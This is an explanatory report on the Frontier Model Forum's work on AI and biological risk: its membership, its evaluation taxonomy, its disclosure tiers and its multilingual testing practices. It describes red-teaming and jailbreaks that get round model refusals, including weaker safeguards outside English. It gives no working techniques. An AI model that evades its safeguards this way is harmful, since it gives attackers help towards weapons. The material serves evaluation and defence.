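# The Frontier Model Forum's work on biological risk and the AI industry's joint positions

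## What the Frontier Model Forum is and why it works on biological risk

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit organisation where leading American AI companies work together on the safety of their most capable models. Four companies founded it in July 2023, and in June 2026 it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members fund it and sit on its board. It works on dangers that could hurt very many people at once, including advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

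The Frontier Model Forum mostly publishes issue briefs, which are short, non-binding papers that state what experts at its member companies agree on. Of the eighteen briefs in its *Publications* list through July 2026, five deal wholly with biology. The first of these came out in December 2024, seventeen months after the Forum was founded.

### Founding and members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. Their joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023) listed four aims: to advance safety research, to identify best practices, to share knowledge with policymakers, academics and civil society, and to support the use of AI on society's biggest problems. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the same announcement on Google's site, gives more detail on how the Forum would pursue these aims, naming technical evaluations, benchmarks and "a public library of solutions".

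By September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page listed three mandates in place of the four aims: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. Solving society's problems is no longer a separate aim, and the page mentions it only when explaining why safe models are worth having.

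Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. Both had to show, the Frontier Model Forum said at the time, that they were building towards or deploying frontier models and had a record of building safety measures into that work. The Forum spelled out its conditions at greater length on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page of June 2025. A member must acknowledge in public that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must give evidence of safety reviews that can delay or suspend the release of a model, and of support for safety research, including evaluations by third parties. And it must take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for them for at least three years. (The Forum does not say there who judges the evidence, or what happens to a member that stops meeting the conditions.)

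A company must also have the means to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide deployment for at least twelve months, on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. A model can therefore qualify without being the best in the world, though the standard rises as the field advances. The Forum deliberately chose this loose definition to let in more companies than the one or two in the lead at any moment. Because the models must be general-purpose, a firm that makes only biological tools (AI software that predicts or designs biological sequences, molecules or organisms) would not qualify, however relevant its products were to biological risk. The Forum also does not represent the whole general-purpose industry, since Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral and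 all the Chinese developers are not members.

Meta's current membership is a little uncertain. The last full list of members comes from Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, who told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026 that the Forum worked with "our six member firms" and named Meta among them (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Later that year, the Forum released a scheme for rating cyberattack-related jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's restrictions. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* includes statements from executives at five members, but none from Meta. The scheme was out by 10 November, when *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) was published.

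This is weak evidence that Meta has left the Forum. In August 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's home page showed only the four founders, omitting both Meta and Amazon, and Amazon was plainly still taking part a few months later. That autumn Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, refused to join rivals in a push to pace AI development, citing liability and competition, according to Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*. But that push was not the Forum's, and no public report of Meta leaving has surfaced. The best count is still six members, though Meta's membership has not been confirmed since June.

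### Who runs it, and on what money

Meserole leads the Forum, overseen by a board with one representative from each member company. The names and titles below come from the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. The last column lists the executives who spoke for their companies in the jailbreak release.

| Company | Joined | Board member and title | Quoted in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 (founder) | Michael Sellitto, Head of Global Affairs | Sarah Heck |
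| Google | July 2023 (founder) | Owen Larter, Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind | Owen Larter |
| Microsoft | July 2023 (founder) | Natasha Crampton, Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer | Natasha Crampton |
| OpenAI | July 2023 (founder) | Sasha Baker, Head of National Security Policy | Sasha Baker |
| Amazon | May 2024 | Nicole Foster, Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML | Hart Rossman |
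| Meta | May 2024 | Polina Zvyagina, Director AI Policy and Governance | no one |

Of the six people with the final say over the Forum, four have "policy" or "affairs" in their job titles, and none is a biologist or a head of safety research. Most of them handle their companies' relations with governments. The scientists work at a lower level, in the working groups, which is a normal arrangement for a trade body.

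The founders also promised an advisory board at the launch, which would have given outsiders a formal role. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page still included a promise of a global advisory board with leaders from across the AI field. The September 2026 version of the page doesn't include it, and the Forum names no advisory board in its annual report. External experts attend its meetings on biology as guests.

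The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations. Such organisations may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it, and Meserole told the House subcommittee that the testimony would avoid "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures". In the same testimony, Meserole still advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones, and to clarify what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export control law. The Forum seems to distinguish campaigning for a particular measure, which it avoids, from telling officials what would help, which it does fairly often. Its policy does not limit what member companies do in their own names.

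The Forum has a small budget, funded by members' fees. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Split evenly, the 2025 figure would be $500,000 per company, though the Forum does not publish what each one pays. In one year, apparently 2024, programmes took 55% of spending and administration took 42%. In the other, programmes took 61% and administration 35%. Development took a few per cent each year. If spending roughly matched revenue, the Forum had a little over $1 million for programmes in 2024 and about $1.8 million in 2025.

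That money has to cover four workstreams: AI-Bio, AI-Cyber, AI Security and Frontier AI Frameworks. It pays for convening experts, writing up what they agree on, and holding occasional public events, such as a session alongside the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. It would not pay for much laboratory science. Research grants come from the separate AI Safety Fund, which the founding companies and several philanthropists set up in 2023 with more than $10 million.

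### Why biology

A person who wants to cause harm with a pathogen needs to know what to do, and needs materials, somewhere to work, and the manual skill to make experiments succeed. People mostly acquire that skill by failing at a bench for years beside someone more experienced. Together, these requirements are very good protection against most people who might try.

An AI model can't directly provide materials or a laboratory, but it can supply knowledge and, unlike a textbook, respond when the reader gets stuck. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know what to ask, and a model can suggest what went wrong from a description or a photograph. That help used to require a knowledgeable colleague, who might have wondered what the work was for. *Latest from the FMF*, the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 update on grants, accordingly says the question for developers and regulators is whether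 models "could enable malicious actors to conduct dangerous virology work".

How much AI models add to biological risk depends largely on what currently stops would-be attackers. A capable model removes much of the barrier if they fail mainly because they lack knowledge and help with troubleshooting, but it may change little if they lack hands-on skill and access to labs and materials. A model's high score on virology questions doesn't settle how much risk it adds, because an untrained person may be unable to use its correct answers.

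The companies' concerns have also changed with the technology. Early on, they worried mostly about chatbots that answer questions. By July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum was writing about agents in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*. Agents are models that plan and carry out long tasks, operating other software as they go. Biological tools normally take some expertise to run, and an agent that can run them for its user might weaken that requirement. The Forum's experts warned that an agent and a tool together may have abilities that testing each separately would not reveal. People well beyond these companies share the concern. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led with contributions from about 100 experts, has a section on biological and chemical risks. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on the report, describes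 "a fundamental shift" in AI's relationship with biological research over the preceding year.

The companies cannot simply delete biology from their models, because vaccine researchers and medical students need much of the same knowledge that would help an attacker. The Forum cites the promise of AI for medicine and the life sciences as a reason to manage the danger carefully.

### The terms of the discussion

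Specialists measure the danger as *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the other resources available to them, such as an internet search. Those other resources are the *baseline*. In an invented example, 10 out of 100 novices complete a harmless laboratory exercise with the internet alone, and 15 out of 100 complete it with the internet and a model. The uplift is five percentage points, a 50% increase. If the comparison group had worked with nothing at all, perhaps none would have succeeded. The uplift would then have been 15 points, and the same model would have looked three times as dangerous. A claim about uplift therefore means little without the baseline, which shifts as AI answers become part of ordinary web search.

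A *safeguard* is a measure that makes misuse harder. Some safeguards are built into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others operate around the model, such as monitoring accounts for suspicious use, or in the wider world, such as sellers of synthetic DNA checking what customers order. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) calls safeguards "mitigation measures".

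A *frontier AI framework* is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The Frontier Model Forum described the usual parts in a February 2026 technical report. The company identifies the main risks, then sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for more scrutiny or stronger safeguards. It tests its models against these thresholds and adds safeguards if a model could enable serious harm without them. Every member of the Forum has published such a framework. Each company writes its own and decides when a model has reached a threshold, so two companies could test similar models and reach different conclusions. Much of the Forum's work on biology aims to reduce these differences.

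It does this largely through the AI-Bio workstream, where biosafety specialists from the companies meet regularly with outside scientists. They discuss how an attack might happen, how to test models, where to set thresholds and which safeguards to use. Some of these discussions stay private because biology is full of *information hazards*, true information that helps someone do harm once it spreads. A detailed account of what a model got right in a dangerous area could be one. There are also *attention hazards*, where publicity draws harmful people to an idea they had not considered. According to the Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page, specialists check everything it publishes on AI and biological threats for both hazards before release. The companies can exchange more sensitive material under a confidential agreement they signed in March 2025, and the Forum's *Progress Update* of February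 2026 confirms that they have used it. There is a good reason for the secrecy, but it means outsiders can judge the Forum only by the work its own experts considered safe to publish.

Practices of this kind are a form of *self-regulation*, in which an industry writes its own rules and enforces them itself, if at all. The Forum's version is mild, since it offers shared definitions and leaves each company to apply them. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that these three members are planning something firmer, a separate standards body without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, modeled on the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier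 AI* (Stan, 2026), the three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

People who watch the Forum disagree about how a common industry voice affects public policy. Some think the companies see the risks first and, by agreeing on definitions and tests, give governments a sound basis for rules. Others think voluntary practices make public rules less likely, or weaker when they come. This scepticism was present from the day of the launch, when Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, wrote of what "may be the first true A.I. lobby".

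## 2023 to 2024: the first shared definitions of biological evaluations

The Forum's first issue brief, *What is red teaming?*, came out in October 2023 and covered exercises in which testers play the attacker and try to draw harmful output from a model. Each of the four founding companies described one of its own exercises, and Anthropic chose biology. Over six months that year, Anthropic had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who probed its model through a private interface without the monitoring that covers its public products. The model sometimes produced accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert's level. This was rare in most of the areas they studied but frequent in others. Anthropic thought that within two or three years, later models without safeguards could let an attacker work faster than with a search engine.

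Anthropic also admitted that red teaming was "more art than science". If another company had run a similar exercise with different experts and questions, nobody could have said whose model was more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in July 2024, still called the measurement of AI safety relatively immature, with little scientific consensus to draw on.

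### How the workstream began

The Frontier Model Forum's *Year in Review* (2023) announced that the four founders were setting up workstreams to develop shared practices. The biology workstream was running by August 2024, when the Forum described a standing group of biosafety experts from member companies and the first workshops with biosecurity researchers from universities, industry and government.

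The group meets "bi-monthly" (most likely every two months), according to the Frontier Model Forum's annual report. The Forum's staff then write briefs on whatever the company specialists and outside experts agree on. The Forum looks for outside experts in virology, microbiology, bioengineering, pandemic preparedness, AI and global security. Domain experts check each text for information and attention hazards before the Forum publishes it, which probably explains why the briefs on biology stay so general.

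On 20 December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published the workstream's first brief, *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. It sorts tests of a model's biological abilities by method (how the test works) and by domain (what it tests). The three methods were already in common use. The Forum had named all three earlier that month in its comment to the US AI Safety Institute, *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024), and a journal article, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, divides the field in much the same way. The brief mostly recorded distinctions that specialists were already making and gave them fixed names.

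### Three methods

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers can run on every new model to compare scores. Grading is usually automatic. The questions may be multiple-choice or open-ended, and the tasks may require the model to act as an agent. A benchmark can also consist of harmful requests, in which case testers count how many the model refuses.

In a *red-team exercise*, people (usually experts) interact with the model and adapt to its responses, often simulating deliberate misuse. This tests the model's safeguards and can reveal dangers that nobody thought to include in a benchmark. The results are harder to compare because they depend heavily on who takes part.

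A *controlled study* tests people instead of the model alone. One group works with the model and a comparison group works with other resources, such as internet search, typically with random assignment. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. Researchers can run such a study at a computer or in a laboratory. It is the most direct of the methods, but it is slow because researchers have to recruit participants and watch them work.

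### Four domains and six stages

*Scientific knowledge* covers general biological facts and concepts. *Scientific reasoning* covers the multi-step work of research, such as reviewing literature or interpreting a graph. Neither is dangerous in itself, and a good biology student needs both.

*Hazardous biological knowledge* is the detailed knowledge someone would need for a particular step in creating a biological threat, including the practical know-how to work out why it failed. The Forum divides this domain into six stages: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification. It drew these stages from earlier schemes, including OpenAI's similar five-step scheme.

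*Automated processes* covers the steps a model can carry out by itself, in software or through laboratory equipment. Explaining a step to a person counts as hazardous knowledge.

Any of these tests can also be a *safeguard evaluation* if the tester runs it after the company has added its protections. A model that refuses every question gets a low score, but it may be able to answer them all. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a general brief published the same day, covers this more fully. It separates safeguard evaluations from *maximal capability evaluations*, which are meant to find the most a model can do before the company adds protections. For the latter, testers may retrain the model or give it extra tools, but only to the extent that a realistic attacker could.

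### The studies of 2023 and 2024 in the grid

An appendix to the biology brief lists 18 public documents that describe or mention biological evaluations. Twelve used benchmarks, six used red-team exercises and six used controlled studies; six documents used two of these methods. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI produced half of the 18, including five of the six with controlled studies. The appendix counts documents rather than experiments, and Meta's two entries, which concern closely related models, may describe the same study.

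The documents on the Forum's list shifted from red teaming toward benchmarks between 2023 and 2024. Two of the three documents from 2023 relied on red teaming alone. None of the fifteen from 2024 did, and eleven of them used benchmarks. The list is short and the Forum calls it non-exhaustive, but the change fits Anthropic's stated aim in 2023 of turning experts' findings into repeatable tests.

The Forum marked each document's method but not its domain, so assigning the domains takes some judgement. BioLLM-Bench, a 2023 bioinformatics benchmark, fits best under scientific knowledge, though parts of it require reasoning. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, measures abilities useful in biology research and belongs under scientific reasoning. BioLP-bench, which tests understanding of laboratory protocols, probably belongs there too, although finding the fault in a protocol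 is close to the troubleshooting that the Forum puts under hazardous knowledge. The WMDP benchmark tests knowledge related to weapons. A 2023 red-team study by Gopal and colleagues examined whether releasing models' weights would give many people access to pandemic agents. OpenAI ran a controlled study of help with biological threats, and RAND, an American research organisation, combined red teaming with a controlled comparison in a study of large-scale attacks.

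| Domain | Benchmark | Red-team exercise | Controlled study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | BioLLM-Bench | none | none |
| Scientific reasoning | LAB-Bench, BioLP-bench | none | none |
| Hazardous biological knowledge | WMDP | Gopal and colleagues, RAND | OpenAI, RAND |
| Automated processes | none | none | none |

The table leaves out the companies' model cards, which often cover several domains at once and might fill some of the empty cells. Some of these gaps hardly matter for safety, such as the lack of a randomised trial on whether a chatbot helps people with ordinary biology facts.

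The bottom row is a more serious gap. None of the 18 titles mentions a test of whether a model can carry out biological work on its own, and such tests remained scarce for some time. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) left out autonomous biological research and models' use of biological tools because no standard benchmarks existed. A later RAND report also found few benchmarks that test whether agents can choose and run specialised biological tools. By June 2026 there was at least one benchmark of agents' biological abilities, ABC-Bench, which is cited in *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of models' refusals. The Forum had named the domain about eighteen months earlier, when very few tests for it existed.

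### What shared categories can and can't settle

Suppose one company reports that its model answered 80% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and another reports that novices did five percentage points better with its model than without it. The taxonomy helps readers see that the first result measures a model's performance and the second measures people's, so they can't use the two to tell which product is more dangerous. This benefit is modest, but people did confuse such results, and regulators need names for the kinds of evidence they want to request.

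Two tests in the same cell of the taxonomy may still not be comparable. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give the example of ProtocolQA, a FutureHouse benchmark, in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. OpenAI changed ProtocolQA's questions from multiple-choice to open-ended to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but scores on the two versions can't be compared, even though both versions would fall in the same cell.

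Even lowering a model's reasoning effort from "max" to "high" can change its score, according to *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the non-profit NTI's plan for a group it convenes with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Evaluators do not always report this setting. NTI adds that none of these evaluations directly measures biological risk. To get from a score to a risk, an analyst also has to specify who the attacker is, how they would cause harm, and why the ability being tested would remove an obstacle to doing so.

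The taxonomy also sets no minimum. It does not specify how many of the six stages companies should cover, what score should cause concern, or whether they must test at all before releasing a model. A company could run one multiple-choice quiz, label it correctly and do no further testing. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed eight developers and found that publicly described benchmarks were the most common biological test in their latest model cards. Models had quickly scored near the top of all these benchmarks, so the scores no longer distinguished stronger models from weaker ones, and Epoch AI was unsure what they implied about risk.

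The same finding also supports the Forum's caution. If the companies had agreed on a pass mark in December 2024, they would probably have based it on the benchmarks of the day, and it would have been outdated within months. The Forum called its scheme preliminary and expected new kinds of evaluation that would not fit it. It promised to map specific threat models onto the taxonomy next, to find the gaps. No such map appears among the titles the Forum had published by the end of July 2026. The Forum may have made one and kept it private, since a list of dangers that nobody tests for would be an information hazard.

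### Who has used it

The Forum was the first to use the taxonomy. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), its March brief on what companies should disclose, built on the three methods.

The most substantial use outside the Forum came from China, where no developer is a member. Shanghai AI Lab, citing the Forum among others, adopted the six stages to describe where a language model could help an attacker. The stages helped it choose two abilities to test in a range of American, European and Chinese models: expert-level knowledge and reasoning, which matters most in ideation and design, and laboratory troubleshooting, which matters most in the build stage. The lab acknowledged that studies of human uplift would be the most direct measure, but used automated benchmarks as a stand-in. Based on those benchmarks, it could not rule out that most of the models had crossed its own early-warning line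 for biological and chemical risk.

McCaslin and colleagues refer readers to the Forum's taxonomy for current methods of biological evaluation. Their checklist asks companies for details the taxonomy lacks, including which model version they tested, which safeguards were active and what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out. The NTI group plans a new taxonomy that builds on the Forum's. It will sort evaluations by purpose and by what was tested, and will treat the conclusions a result can support separately. The group's participants come from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, a wider membership than the Forum's, but they too work by invitation and do not publish a list of names.

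None of these users is a regulator. So far, the taxonomy's influence outside the Forum seems limited to researchers using it as a convenient reference.

### Adding languages and cultures in 2026

The 2024 scheme does not cover the language in which a test is given. The Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, published on 7 July 2026, covers this topic and extends the discussion from biology to chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and those on weapons and cyberattacks are mostly in English. Attackers can use other languages, in which a model's safeguards may work less well. Some technical knowledge is also available mainly in other languages, so a test in English may understate what the model can do.

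The Forum adds two dimensions, language and culture, and wants companies to test them separately and together. The evidence that language matters is fairly good. In a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Protections against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest of the safeguards, especially outside English. Automatic grading also differed materially from human experts' judgement in several languages, most of all Japanese and Telugu, so a company relying on it could have misread its results.

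The case for culture is weaker. The Forum's main example is a Singaporean challenge in which over 350 people from nine Asian countries got language models to produce more than 1,000 stereotypes. That is evidence about bias, and the Forum concedes that the link to weapons needs more work. Its better argument is that local conditions affect risk. In a country with weak controls on biological materials, an answer that would be fairly harmless elsewhere may give an attacker real help.

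The Forum says more firmly than in 2024 that tests for these dangers should measure uplift, not just whether the model obeys its company's policy. Measuring uplift requires a separate baseline for each language, built from the web searches and reference works available in it. Suppose the novices in the earlier invented example, whose successes rose from 10 in 100 to 15 with a model, were working in English. In a language with fewer scientific websites, suppose 4 in 100 succeed with the internet alone and 11 with the model. Fewer people in the second group succeed with the model, but its uplift is seven percentage points instead of five. A company that used the English baseline of 10 for both groups would find an uplift of only one point in the second.

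Testing everything in every language is impossible, so the Forum suggests dividing languages into tiers. Companies would run full tests in a first group of languages, chosen partly by number of speakers and by where threats come from. They would run basic tests in a second group, and for the rest they would ensure a minimum level of safety and do some research. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages, because an attacker can use any language that works, however few people speak it.

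Even the first tier would be hard to staff. The Forum prefers tests that native speakers write from scratch, because translated English tests can miss dangers that have no English equivalent, and for biology the writers must also be experts in the field. Each extra translator or translation service increases the risk that sensitive material will leak, and export controls may restrict who can see the questions. The Forum therefore looks to government AI safety institutes, which can bring together local experts and provide secure facilities. It does not say which languages belong in the first tier or how low the safety floor may be.

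## March 2025: what companies should publish about biological evaluations

Three months after naming the kinds of biological test, the Frontier Model Forum published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), an issue brief dated 18 March on how much a company should reveal about the results. The brief sorts the contents of an evaluation report into items for the public, items only for trusted networks of experts, and items only for the few parties who can act on them.

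The Forum says that people are more likely to trust a result if they can see how the company reached it, and that other researchers can then repeat the test, compare it with their own and find its weaknesses. But publishing these details may also create information and attention hazards.

The Forum wants companies to share information more widely only when they have "high confidence" that doing so will not create either hazard.

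### What goes to whom

| Audience | Items |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question; scientific domain; general method; full method for public benchmarks; profile of participants; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings in general terms\*; results on public benchmarks; limitations |
| Trusted networks | Fully specified threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis and interpretation\*; how testers enhanced the model\* |
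| Private | Specific vulnerabilities of a model\*; training data; private datasets |

The asterisks mark eight of the eighteen items, whose audience may change with the result.

For a benchmark, the Frontier Model Forum wants companies to publish one example question, with anything hazardous redacted, such as the name of a virus. For a study with human participants, it wants them to report the participants' expertise in biology, their experience with the model and how well they did. It also wants companies to disclose limitations, such as having too few participants to detect an effect.

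Trusted networks include government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers and important suppliers. They may see the full *threat model*, which describes who might attack, how, and where AI would help, though the Forum would keep the worst scenarios mostly private even from these networks. The detailed methods of uplift studies are also to be shared with trusted networks at most. Uplift studies, the most direct kind of evidence, are therefore among the least public, although the laboratory trial that the Forum funded led to a public paper.

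The Forum says details of a specific vulnerability should go only to those who need to know, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency. They may share the details more widely once the developer has fixed the vulnerability, or after a set period such as 12 months. Data used to improve a model's performance on a biological benchmark should also stay private, but a company may announce that it left out a whole subject, such as virology. The Forum also sees some value in evaluators sharing private test sets through trusted networks, including the Forum. Its members signed their confidential sharing agreement that month.

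### Two disagreements

The experts disagreed about *model enhancements*, such as the extra training (fine-tuning) or added software for planning and using tools (scaffolding) with which testers try to get the most out of a model. Without knowing what they tried, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak effort. Many experts therefore wanted companies to publish these details. Others worried about giving attackers a recipe, and the Frontier Model Forum found too little agreement to make them public. It suggests that companies could publish the hours spent or general principles, such as whether the model could use tools. (Its own summary table puts even "high-level" enhancements in the trusted tier, so the brief is not quite consistent here.)

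The experts also differed over how much a company should publish when it makes an "inability safety claim", a claim that its model lacks some dangerous ability. Some thought such a claim called for more openness about everything. If the model can't do the task, describing the test should reveal little sensitive information, and outsiders need to check a claim the company uses to argue that its model is safe. A company whose model has crossed a capability threshold, by contrast, might publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

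The Forum treats these two disagreements separately, but they are closely connected. A claim that a model cannot do something is only as good as the effort to prove it wrong, so even if a company published the questions, the scores and the experts' results, a sceptic would still want to know how hard the testers had tried to get the model to succeed.

### Sorting an imagined report

A hypothetical company is about to release a model that might help novices troubleshoot laboratory work. It runs a public benchmark and a private set of 80 questions, and asks six virologists to act as a red team. In one case, the model scores 30% on the private questions, against 50% for human experts, and the red team gets nothing useful out of it. In another, the model scores 70% and the red team finds a reliable way round its refusals.

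| Content of the report | Reassuring result | Alarming result |
|---|---|---|
| Research question and type of test | Public | Public |
| Branch of biology | Public | Perhaps only "biology" in public |
| Method and score on the public benchmark | Public | Public |
| Score on the private questions | Public, beside the experts' 50% | Perhaps only an overall risk level in public |
| One sample question | Public, with redactions | Trusted networks or private, if it would reveal a hazard |
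| Virologists' qualifications | Public | Public, perhaps in less detail |
| Full threat model | Trusted networks | Trusted networks, or mostly private if the potential harm is very great |
| Enhancements | Hours spent in public, details for trusted networks | Trusted networks or private |
| The way round the refusals | Nothing to report | Private until fixed |
| The other 79 questions | Private | Private |

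Several of these placements are judgement calls, because the Forum's recommendations are general. The public benchmark stays public because anyone with access to the model could run it. The model's name would probably stay public too. The Forum allows evaluators to withhold it in some cases, but that makes more sense in a study comparing several models than in a release report that names the model on its cover.

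The change may protect people from a real hazard, but it also means the public learns least about the most worrying models. If companies followed the scheme consistently, readers could take an unusually thin report as a hint of a problem.

### A stricter standard from outside

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for what model reports should contain about chemical and biological benchmarks. They had consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria, covering the threat, how the test was built and graded, how the model was enhanced, its scores, the comparison with people, and the conclusions. A report gets a full point, half a point or nothing for each. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it gets full marks on every criterion. The grades apply only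 to the reporting, so a company could get full marks for a thorough description of a poor test.

| Subject | The Forum, March 2025 | McCaslin and colleagues, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests covered | Benchmarks, red teaming and controlled studies | Benchmarks, with preliminary advice on uplift studies |
| Threat | Research question in public, full threat model for trusted networks | Type of attacker, route to misuse and abilities of concern, all in public |
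| Example question | One, with redactions | One with a sample answer, with redactions, and a note on how typical it is |
| Enhancements | At most the effort and general principles in public | Prompts, tools, computing limits and any fine-tuning data |
| Meaning of the scores | Overall risk level in public, detailed interpretation for trusted networks | Scores that would rule an ability in or out, and evidence that would have changed the conclusion |
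| Hazardous details | Share with trusted networks or keep private | Give to an independent party and publish that party's statement |

The two schemes conflict most directly over enhancements and the interpretation of results. The Forum would keep fine-tuning data private, but McCaslin and colleagues require a description of it for full marks. They also want a company to disclose how long its safety staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed. The Forum lists neither item, and disclosing them seems unlikely to help an attacker.

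Both proposals allow companies to withhold details that are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues want the public to know that an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, has seen the withheld material and will vouch for it. Under the Forum's scheme, a company may show the material to a trusted expert or to no one, and it does not have to tell readers which.

### How the members' reports compare

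In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded three reports against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out between April and June 2025, after the Forum's brief but before STREAM. Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were each met, at least in part, for at least one test in the three reports. The other seven were not met in any report. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least in part, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic's best-documented test and 11 of 20 for one of OpenAI's.

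The companies unsurprisingly missed some points of a standard that did not yet exist. More significantly, none of the three reports included an example benchmark question, although the companies' own Forum had already made the undemanding recommendation to publish one. That recommendation was only weeks or months old, so the companies may have had little time to adapt.

Missing details can change what a result seems to mean. OpenAI tested o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. OpenAI used a version where the model picks a single answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later ran its recommended version, where the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement. Google DeepMind compared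 Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others, although the experts took a harder version of one test.

Reed and colleagues were applying a standard they had all helped write, STREAM, and they note that other reviewers might grade differently. They gave the companies' safety teams a chance to object, and they chose three of the most detailed reports available. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared companies' evaluations in *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It rated Anthropic's biological and chemical reporting as highly detailed and Google DeepMind's as moderately detailed. It found no such evaluations for R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

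Reporting has improved since then, at least at OpenAI. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes four tests of whether the model could help novices with laboratory work, and gives the number of questions in each, the source of the expert comparison and the score that would cause concern. On one 60-question test, Astra scored 63%, well below the experts' 80%. But it had refused many questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted those refusals as successes. Readers who saw only the first figure would have drawn the wrong conclusion. OpenAI treated the model as highly capable in biology after it exceeded the concern level on three of the four tests, and added that laboratory studies might change that judgement.

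OpenAI disclosed less about enhancements. It listed the tools and data available in some harder tests of biological design, but otherwise mentioned only "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". That is roughly what the Forum's compromise allows, and much less than McCaslin and colleagues want.

In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, another 2026 model, Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare expertise needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agreed that this was probably right on the public evidence, but had reservations about how Anthropic reached it. The conclusion relied heavily on the judgement of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three had given feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimated that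 human participants in one automated test had received two to ten times the resources given to the model, so its score might understate its ability. They could make that estimate because Anthropic had published the model's computing allowance, a detail that helps critics without obviously helping attackers.

### Do the tiers protect the public or the companies?

Critics can fairly object that the tiers let a company withhold what outsiders need to check its work. The company runs the test, judges how hazardous the result is, and decides who may see the unpublished details. McCaslin and colleagues cite tobacco firms and Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests as reasons not to take an industry's safety evidence on faith.

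Secrecy also serves commercial interests. The Frontier Model Forum justifies its tiers mainly by hazard, but it cites "proprietary concerns" as a reason to withhold training data and lets companies keep their own benchmarks private for similar reasons. Anthropic's redacted *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists proprietary information, material that could help attackers and unfinished analysis among the things removed, but readers can't tell from that list why any particular passage is missing.

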